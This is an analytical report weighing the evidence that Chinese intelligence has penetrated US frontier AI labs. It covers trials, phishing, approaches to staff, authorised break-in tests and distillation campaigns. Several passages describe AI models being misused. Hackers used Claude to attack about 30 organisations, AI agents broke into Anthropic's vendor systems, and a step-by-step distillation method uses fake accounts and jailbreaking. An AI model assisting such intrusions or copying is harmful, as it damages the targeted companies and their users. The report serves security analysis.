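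Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by hiding his link to a Chinese university. During the trial, his lawyers asked for an acquittal under Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which applies when the evidence could not support a conviction. The judge heard their arguments but put off his ruling, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and Judge Varlan later acquitted Hu, who had by then lost his job. Varlan wrote that there was "ultimately no evidence" that Hu meant to deceive NASA about the research grants, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Hu's lawyer said the FBI had been so eager to find Chinese espionage that it "concocted a crime where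 one did not exist".

The Ding prosecutors seem to have had this history in mind. They told the jury that it is not a crime to start a company in China or to want China to succeed. Ding's lawyers still argued after the trial that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Chhabria rejected that claim in June.

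A lab that treated its Chinese staff the way the China Initiative treated academics would lose talented researchers, since so many of the best come from China. It might also become easier to spy on. A security team most needs to hear from an engineer whose parents in China are visited by the police, but he will probably say nothing if he expects to lose his job for reporting it.

### Why prosecutions undercount spying

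A theft becomes a criminal case only if the company notices it, tells the authorities and can identify the thief. Google nearly failed to notice a theft. In the late 1980s, the FBI caught a suspected Chinese agent at a Silicon Valley firm, but the firm refused to help with a prosecution and the case went no further.

The authorities then have to decide whether a trial is worth revealing their evidence, because defendants are entitled to see the evidence against them. Without an indictment, agents can deport a suspect, feed him false information or quietly ask his employer to move him to other work. US authorities cannot arrest a suspect who has reached China. If Google had learned of Ding's presentation ten days later, he might well have been on his flight to China.

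Prosecutors also tend to charge what they can prove. A thief who works for the MSS may leave plenty of evidence that he copied files but none that shows for whom, and nobody could then tell him from an ordinary thief by looking only at the charges. Ding's case can't be assumed to be an example of this.

Criminal cases also become public long after the conduct begins. Ding's indictment became public 22 months after his first upload, and Liew's came 13 years after his alleged scheme began. If a Chinese service recruited someone at a frontier lab in 2025, a case might not become public until 2027 or much later.

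The people who end up in court are probably the careless ones, so the cases are a poor guide to how a professional would work. For all these reasons, the true number of thefts for Chinese services could be well above the public count of zero. But the same reasons apply to thefts of jet engine and pigment technology, and prosecutors have won convictions for those. Court records don't show whether the labs' count is still zero because they became important targets only recently, because their thieves are better, or because there have been few thefts to find.

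## Recorded intrusions, approaches to staff and authorised break-in tests

Many break-ins never reach a court and become public when a company, security firm or newspaper describes them. The best-documented real break-in at a frontier lab was at OpenAI in 2023, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual. The clearest attack on a lab's staff by a suspected Chinese group failed. Two security start-ups got into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and each told the lab what it had found. The table shows which level of the claim about China the public evidence on each incident supports.

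| Incident | Date | What the outsider reached | Attribution and confidence | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's messaging | Early 2023 | Staff discussions with details of GPT-4 | Private individual, in the executives' belief; grounds not public | None, unless the executives were wrong |
| SweetSpecter e-mails to OpenAI staff | 2024 | Nothing, according to OpenAI | "Suspected" China-based group | Targeting |
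| TA419 e-mails to AI policy experts | February 2026 onwards | No confirmed break-in | China-aligned, in Proofpoint's judgement | None for the labs themselves |
| Approach to a Google AI engineer | 2026 | Nothing known | "Very probably" a spy, according to Google; no country named | Targeting, but not necessarily by China |
| Approach to an OpenAI employee in a park | Not public | Not public | A spy, according to OpenAI's staff training; no country named | Targeting, but not necessarily by China |
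| Hacktron's test at OpenAI | 23–25 July 2026 | Staff accounts and the main code repository | Hacktron identified itself | None; it shows an opportunity |
| Cathedral's test at Anthropic | October 2026 | Slack messages, meeting transcripts, sales and staff records | Cathedral identified itself | None; it shows an opportunity |

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

According to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, the hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means staff were discussing GPT-4 where every colleague, and anyone with a colleague's stolen login, could read about it.

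OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. Two people familiar with the incident told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that the executives didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security because they believed the hacker was acting alone, with "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

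The executives may well have been right about the hacker, but neither the Times nor Reuters reports their reasons. The best available check was to have the FBI compare the hacker's tools and servers with those of known Chinese groups, but OpenAI did not call the FBI. A hacker with "no known ties" could also be a freelancer who looks for a buyer afterwards, as some Chinese hacking contractors do. Still, no public evidence connects this hacker with China. The breach is easy to misremember as a Chinese operation because press accounts usually mention it alongside Aschenbrenner's memo about Chinese spying.

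Lab executives in those years also seem to have thought less was at stake. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned it, though it might speed up a bad actor later on. Executives who held that view would have had little reason to report a stolen chat log to the FBI.

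The breach became public because people inside the company talked, but not until July 2024, about 15 months after the all-hands meeting. So a break-in can stay out of the press for more than a year even when a whole company has heard about it, and one known only to a security team could presumably stay hidden for longer.

### E-mails from suspected Chinese groups

OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a group called SweetSpecter had tried to phish its employees earlier that year. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer-support e-mails with malware attached. If opened, the attachments would have let the group take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing controls had kept the e-mails out of their corporate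 accounts.

This case is good evidence of targeting. OpenAI described the group only as suspected to be based in China and did not tie it to the MSS or the army. The Chinese government routinely denies such allegations. The case is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because a company can report only the attacks it notices, and a better-made campaign might have got past the same controls.

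The campaign that Proofpoint made public on 1 October 2026 is weaker evidence about the labs, although it used Anthropic's name. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and links it to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to Stan. From July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist, to invite experts to join an AI policy panel that didn't exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or asked for passwords.

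The group approached fewer than ten people. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, and saw no attempt to steal technology. That fits the people approached, who could tell Beijing a good deal about the next round of chip controls but nothing about how to train a model. Since at least 2025, the group has also targeted defence companies, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

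A third report concerns misuse of a lab's product rather than a break-in at the lab. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack around 30 companies and government agencies, succeeding in a small number of cases, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). The hackers used Claude as customers, so they didn't need access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic did not report that they had any. The company noticed them in September, spent ten days mapping the operation and banned their accounts as it found them.

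OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to name suspected Chinese hackers in these cases, so the fact that neither has announced a successful Chinese break-in is slight evidence that there hasn't been one. The evidence is weak because companies have less reason to announce that spies have read their research than to announce that they blocked an attack or caught a customer's misuse, which makes their security teams look competent.

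### Approaches to staff

The New York Times published *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* on 2 December 2026. The Italian outlet Key4biz summarises the investigation, for which reporters examined court documents and interviewed more than 20 former law enforcement officials, technology employees and security experts.

Its most detailed story about a lab concerns an engineer in Google's AI division. Earlier in 2026, a woman started talking to him at a gym in New York. She said she came from a California town near his hometown and that she also loved climbing. He turned down an invitation to dinner, then ran into her the next day near his hotel. He found the coincidences suspicious and reported them to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy.

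The summary omits which country the woman worked for and how Google reached its conclusion. Two meetings and some convenient biographical details would be enough to justify warning the engineer, but not to convince a court. If Google had firmer evidence, such as proof of a false identity, it would have good reason not to publish it.

A member of Google's security team also told the Times that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses friendship or seduction to get at secrets, had nearly doubled over the past year, and that many of the attempts involved staff in the AI division. The scale is unclear without the underlying numbers, since a rise from five cases to nine and a rise from 50 to 95 would both fit. Some of the increase may come from staff reporting more of the attempts, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave staff new warnings about strangers in 2026.

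For comparison, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recorded about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 7% more than the year before. Its figure covers companies and universities with security clearances, so it probably leaves out most attempts against AI labs. If Google's estimate is accurate, approaches to its staff are growing much faster than approaches to traditional defence contractors, as one would expect if intelligence services had recently given AI a higher priority.

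OpenAI has told staff a similar story in training sessions, according to UDN, which cites The Wall Street Journal. In the story, a stranger who turned out to be a spy took a child to a San Francisco park and befriended an employee who was also there with a child, in order to draw out information about work. This report also names no country, and it doesn't say whether the employee revealed any information.

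Not all of these cases can be attributed to China. The Times found that Russia, Gulf states and rival companies also spy on American technology firms, and Dorfman and Cadell add allies such as France and Israel. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating a Palantir employee, and investigators believe he was acting for Russia. Alfozan, the engineer arrested at OpenAI that month, is Saudi. China probably accounts for a large share of the approaches to AI staff, given its motives and the size of its intelligence services, but nobody has published a breakdown by country.

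Key4biz mentions a Google employee with ties to China who took more than 2,000 confidential files about the company's data-centre network. This is probably Linwei Ding, with the files counted differently, so it shouldn't be treated as another theft. The MSS also reportedly recruited a woman to get close to Jensen Huang (Moon, 2026, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*), but he heads a chip maker, not a frontier AI lab.

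Security teams mostly hear about the approaches that failed. An engineer who trusts a new friend has no reason to report her, and may be afraid to if he has already told her too much. Austin Berglas, who used to run the FBI's cyber branch in New York, told the Times that the public cases are only the tip of the iceberg, especially in AI. He is probably right that there are more, but the known approaches don't show how many succeeded.

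A former Meta executive quoted by UDN said that researchers from different San Francisco labs are often roommates, and that the labs' precautions against spies barely exist in practice. If so, an agent at one lab could learn about another from a roommate, without having to seek out its staff, and one recruit could damage several companies. The executive did not describe a case of this.

### Hacktron at OpenAI

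The approaches show that somebody is trying to get in. Two authorised break-in tests in 2026 showed how quickly a skilled outsider could succeed.

Three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron began looking for security flaws at OpenAI on 23 July. In less than 72 hours they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to reach the company's main code repository, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to a documentation file. OpenAI did not accept the change, and the researchers say they stopped without reading or downloading any source code.

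The researchers could probably have gone further, because employees can connect other services to ChatGPT and Codex. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) quotes the team describing what it could in theory have reached as "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails". The team never tested this, so it is only an estimate, and the researchers gain attention when they estimate the potential damage to be high.

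The value of what they reached is disputed. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told The Wall Street Journal that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, which make its models faster and more efficient, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. OpenAI later told Reuters that the repository doesn't contain critical details of its models. The disagreement may be about what counts as critical. Both sides agree that the model weights are kept elsewhere.

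OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, reduced what the affected logins could do and cancelled the exposed ones. Hacktron says the fix came about 14 hours after the report. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes, which is compatible with the researchers' account if those reads were part of proposing the change. In the statement that Mint quotes, OpenAI thanks the researchers for getting in touch and doesn't claim to have spotted them first. If it hadn't spotted them by then, a malicious intruder might have stayed for some time.

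The authorisation was only partial. OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on 1 September under its programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, but said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse" (The Hacker News, 2026). The researchers had, along the way, broken into the software of Discourse, a separate company that hosts OpenAI's public forum.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

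Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic under a similar reward programme. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

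The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including channels where staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic describes this as a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems, which held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners. It says the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Anthropic's leaves out how useful the Slack messages could be to a rival developer, a point Joshua Saxe made in the Vox report that Lebanon24 relayed.

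Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. If Anthropic needed Cathedral to tell it the full extent of the intrusion, its monitoring missed part of it. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

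Anthropic also thinks Cathedral exaggerated how much the test matters for national security. Both companies have money at stake. News of the test broke hours after Anthropic filed to go public, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has recently won contracts from three federal agencies, according to Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post. Marc Andreessen, who said in 2024 that he assumed China had penetrated the labs, sits on Cathedral's board.

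Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and has a less obvious stake. He called the discovery serious and said that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but that the whole industry struggles with this. Other security researchers told TRT Haber that the test exposed a lapse in basic precautions and was not a sophisticated attack. Many attackers could have exploited such a lapse, which in one respect makes the finding worse for Anthropic.

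### From a successful test to a Chinese presence

An unnamed senior Trump administration official said of Cathedral's test that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do it, the Chinese might not be far behind. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, called his own team "just three guys with Claude and Codex subscriptions" and thought it weaker than Chinese hackers.

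The official's basic point is sound, though he undersold Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and counts a former chief data officer of the Pentagon among its founders. The MSS has far more people than either start-up, and it doesn't have to stop once it has shown it can break in. It would also have the AI tools that both teams relied on. Hacktron had special access to one version of Claude but succeeded only after Anthropic released a newer model, and the 2025 campaign shows that Chinese hackers can get accounts too, at least until Anthropic notices them. So a Chinese service that made a serious effort in 2026 could probably have read internal messages at Anthropic or code at OpenAI.

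The tests fall far short of showing that China can take either company's models at any time. Neither team reached model weights, and Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking the software that Anthropic had written itself without making progress. Both intrusions lasted days at most, so they can't show how long a spy would go unnoticed. A careful spy would attract less attention than a team in a hurry, but would have to stay inside undetected for months while the lab replaced software, cancelled old logins and fixed the flaws that people like Hacktron reported.

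A successful break-in test shows that a lab's defences can be breached, but establishing whether China has breached them takes other evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a person thinks a lab's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a Chinese service would have got into 60% of weak labs and 10% of strong ones. Their estimate that it has got into this lab is then 35%. If a successful test persuades them that the defences are weak, the estimate rises to 60%. Further successful tests leave it there, because they only confirm that the defences are weak. The estimate now depends on how often Chinese services actually get into weakly defended labs, which break-in tests cannot measure.

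The labs can find out more by checking whether anyone else used the same flaws earlier. According to Inc. Russia, there is no sign that anyone did at Anthropic. If someone searched the records properly, that is better evidence than having no report at all, but it covers only those flaws and the period for which records survive. OpenAI's statement about "limited reads" describes what its review of the Hacktron incident found, and leaves open whether anyone else got in the same way before 23 July.

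## What Chinese models and copying campaigns imply about access

If Chinese intelligence had been reading the labs' secrets for years, Chinese AI models might show it. Some people think these models are so good that China must have someone inside the labs. Others draw the opposite conclusion because Chinese companies work hard to copy American models from the outside, which seems unnecessary for anyone with a source inside.

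### How distillation works

Copying a rival's model by distillation takes only what a customer has. A developer could go about it like this:

1. It gets access to the American model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).
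2. It sends thousands of prompts on a skill it wants its own model to learn, such as finding bugs in software, and saves the answers. Where possible it gets the American model to write out its reasoning, because a model can learn more from worked steps than from a bare answer.
3. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model, the "student", on the rest.
4. It may also have the American model grade the student's attempts, and then train the student to produce more answers like the ones that scored well.

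In the third step, the training software checks the probability the student assigned to each word in the American model's saved answers. The penalty for each word is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.7 for 50%. The software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. After training on enough answers, the student responds much as the American model would.

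A distilled model imitates the American model best on the kinds of question the developer asked. The developer never sees the American model's weights, code or training methods, and it can't copy a model that nobody outside the lab can use. It still has to build the student's general abilities with its own chips and engineers. Distillation therefore doesn't require a spy, and even many proven cases would not establish that Chinese intelligence had tried to get into a lab, let alone that it had standing access.

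### The accusations of 2026

In a letter dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said Chinese companies used third-party routers, services that pass requests along, to get around its access restrictions.

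Eleven days later Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September it attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs and published much larger figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises.

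| Company | Exchanges with Claude reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
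| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the campaigns. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and DeepSeek about 0.9 million a day over two weeks. Alibaba's two totals are also hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May and June, more than 122 million of the larger total remain. Either the traffic jumped after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The counts measure how much the companies asked and are weak evidence of how much their models improved.

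Anthropic said in a February post that it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It had compared internet addresses, payment patterns and the data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Nobody has published evidence this specific about a Chinese spy at a frontier lab. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records, and the company used the post to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

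According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Chinese models to drop their usual self-descriptions. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. This suggests deliberate copying, but the internet is full of chatbot output, and a developer could pick some up by accident while collecting training text.

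On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In the passage quoted by Lawfare, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, he claimed only that the resulting copies appear to match American models on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

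In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also matched companies to the models they had allegedly copied, alleging, for example, that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

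SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of R1 and V3, and lists GPT-5 among the targets. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the first versions of both models, so it can't have helped to train those versions. The agencies may have meant later ones.

The accused companies have said very little. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February. Alibaba did not respond even to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) reports that none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment.

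Chinese officials and commentators have answered in their place. China's embassy called the Kratsios memorandum's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, and the Ministry of Commerce later called the American allegations "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is a common industry technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back. Distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, but that doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts. Critics also point out that American labs are accused of training on other people's work without permission, which bears on whether the labs deserve sympathy but not on whether the campaigns took place.

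### Two meanings of theft

News outlets soon conflated distillation with espionage. The headline of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) replaces Kratsios's "entities" with China and describes a commercial product's answers as secrets. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) goes further and describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. It then presents an Anthropic project that finds software flaws as a defence against such campaigns. Fixing software flaws helps keep out hackers, but it would do little to stop distillation by a paying customer who only asks the model questions.

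The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes President Trump's agenda, combined the two on purpose. Its brief, *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), treats distillation, direct theft, sabotage and steps toward nationalising China's AI industry as parts of one "coordinated campaign". Yusuf Mahmood made much the same case to the House committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) on 16 April 2026, the day the brief came out.

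Mahmood's evidence on distillation is fairly good. He relies on the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and on a 2025 report in which the House committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

His evidence on theft from inside the labs is much thinner, and most of it comes from sources others had already used. He repeats claims by Gladstone's interviewees and by Aschenbrenner, and cites the phishing e-mails to OpenAI staff, though he names the group behind them differently in his testimony and his brief. He also infers from past Chinese spying on other industries that similar campaigns against AI companies are "no doubt underway", which is likely if it means only that the companies are being targeted.

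Mahmood also told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Linwei Ding's thefts from Google. No such officers appear in the evidence reported from Ding's trial. Without them, the case lacks the link Mahmood needed between theft from a lab and the Chinese state.

The evidence that Beijing directs the distillers is also weak. Mahmood writes that Chinese developers act with the support of the Communist Party's "national security apparatus". The support he documents consists of cheap electricity for data centres, vouchers for computing time, and the confiscation of DeepSeek researchers' passports. These measures show that the government cares about its AI companies and can control them, but not that it ordered them to distil Claude. The brief recommends that the US intelligence agencies prepare a formal estimate of "the extent of state support", which would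 be unnecessary if the extent were known.

The September advisory is more careful, saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that it presents no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop paraphrases the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice, which is a stronger claim than awareness. Chinese officials very likely knew about the campaigns, because American newspapers had been covering them since February. But a government can know what its companies are doing without having planned it or involved its intelligence services.

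Calling distillation "theft" is debatable. Distillers who use false details break the labs' terms of service, but current American export controls don't cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

### Whether keeping up proves a spy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to figures Mahmood gave the committee. Some people find that gap suspiciously small, given that Chinese companies have far fewer chips.

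The comparison covers only released models, so it leaves out whatever either side keeps private. Developers also like to announce that they have caught up. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Moonshot claimed in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was on a par with Claude Fable 5. But if Kratsios is right about select benchmarks, a distilled model may do better on tests than in use.

Chinese developers could stay this close without any spies. They can use distillation, read published research, learn from downloadable models released by other Chinese companies, and hire former employees of American companies. They also do a good deal of research themselves. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. A company that starts second can also waste less effort on dead ends, because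 its rivals' products show which goals are achievable.

Mahmood argues that the lag is too steady for independent innovation and is better explained by a cycle in which Chinese developers distil each new American model and release their own a few months later. That may be part of the explanation, but the gap would also stay steady if both sides improved at about the same rate for any other reason. Epoch's single average starts in 2023, and the campaigns in the September advisory started in late 2024, so the average can't show whether the gap changed after they began. If the gap was about as wide before the campaigns as after, something else was probably keeping it steady.

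His explanation also leaves less Chinese progress to attribute to spying. If Chinese progress follows each American release by a few months, Chinese developers are probably learning from the released product. A spy could pass on a new method while the lab was still training the model, so the Chinese version might arrive much sooner. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development also weakens the penetration claim, though it may be exaggerated. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written a few months earlier, concluded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese lab.

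### Whether distillation rules one out

The opposite argument is that companies with standing access would not need to distil and would not be seven months behind. The security official in Gladstone's anecdote reasoned similarly.

Anthropic's account of the campaigns gives some support to this argument. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A company with the weights could run Claude on its own machines, read the reasoning directly, and distil the model without fake accounts and without Anthropic noticing. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests it had been waiting for the release like everyone else. So these companies probably didn't have the weights of the Claude models they were copying.

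Conclusions about Chinese intelligence are much harder to draw. The MSS might have the weights but not share them, because every engineer who learned of them could expose the source. In his brief, Mahmood warns that if China nationalised its AI industry, researchers could tell the state's spies what to collect. He presents this as a future danger, which suggests that he doesn't think spies and developers work together that closely yet.

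Stolen secrets may also be useless without enough computing power. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. A stolen method for a huge training run would do little for a company without the computing power to carry it out. Limited computing power better explains unused training methods than unused weights, since running a model takes far less of it than training one.

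A company with stolen methods might distil anyway, because distillation is inexpensive and even a better training method needs good data. A source at OpenAI also wouldn't help a company copy Claude.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that China has standing access to a lab. They put the chance of Chinese companies distilling on a large scale at 60% if China has that access and 90% if it doesn't. After seeing the distillation, they should lower their estimate of access to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14%. If they were sure that the MSS shared nothing with companies, they would consider distillation equally likely in both cases, and their estimate would stay at 20%.

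The labs' efforts to block distillation may provide a better test. Anthropic said in October 2026 that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reports. If other labs manage the same and Chinese models fall further behind, distillation probably explains much of how they had kept up. The effect could take a while to show, because Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, as CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues. If the gap stays at about seven months despite the safeguards, Chinese developers' own research would be the most obvious explanation, but stolen secrets would become somewhat harder to dismiss.

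## What US and Chinese officials have said and done

US intelligence agencies are better placed than journalists or former lab employees to know whether China has agents inside the labs, because they can intercept Chinese communications and recruit Chinese officials. But no serving US official appears to have said publicly that a Chinese intelligence service has penetrated a named frontier lab. Officials have spoken about Chinese hacking in general and about distillation, and they have ordered some help for the labs.

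### The 2026 threat assessment

In the March 2026 edition of their annual joint report on the threats they consider most serious, the US intelligence agencies called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). This is the strongest relevant statement in the report's sections on AI and hacking. At most, it implies that China targets the labs, since they are private companies, but those sections don't mention them.

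In the AI section, the agencies call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to overtake the United States by 2030. They attribute China's rapid adoption of AI to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and don't list theft as a cause. But the passage is about how widely China uses AI, so the agencies had little reason to discuss how Chinese developers learned to build their models.

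In the section on hacking, the agencies discuss insiders in connection with North Korea, whose IT workers use false credentials to get jobs at companies. They describe no similar Chinese scheme in that section.

These omissions are weak evidence that the labs are safe. The same section leaves out Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups that US officials had already accused of breaking into American infrastructure and telephone networks. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the report's analysis of hacking but criticized the agencies for hedging on specific operations still under way. If the agencies left out publicly known intrusions, they would probably not reveal a secret one in the same document. The report also covers only information available by 14 March.

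### Other official warnings

The most forceful official accusations concern distillation. The White House made serious charges against Chinese companies in its April 2026 memorandum, as did the security agencies in their September advisory, but neither document accuses a Chinese intelligence service of trying to get into a lab.

Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, came closer to discussing insiders in a video for American companies. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* summarises his remarks. He said foreign intelligence officers now use online consulting companies and AI-generated personas to approach people. They first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and later for company secrets. He also said some foreign actors get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, helped by accomplices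 who hide where the workers are.

The remote-job scheme closely resembles the North Korean one in the threat assessment, so it shouldn't count as evidence of Chinese agents. The summary doesn't name a country or a lab, and Rozhavsky was talking about industries ranging from advanced technology to farming.

Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, made a more specific accusation in September 2026. According to Dorfman and Cadell, it warned that a Beijing research institute with ties to the MSS was covertly funding AI and cybersecurity research to improve the ministry's spying. If MI5 is right, the MSS wants outside expertise in AI and hides its role in obtaining it, but funding research is very different from placing an agent at OpenAI.

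On 5 November, three House committee chairmen called Alice Huang, the executive close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). They thus attributed the claim to the press without vouching for it themselves.

### Help for willing companies

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to help protect the most advanced American AI. Most of the memorandum, which he issued on 5 June, is about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. One paragraph deals with securing the companies' technology. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The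 partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises that test AI systems by attacking them;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers.

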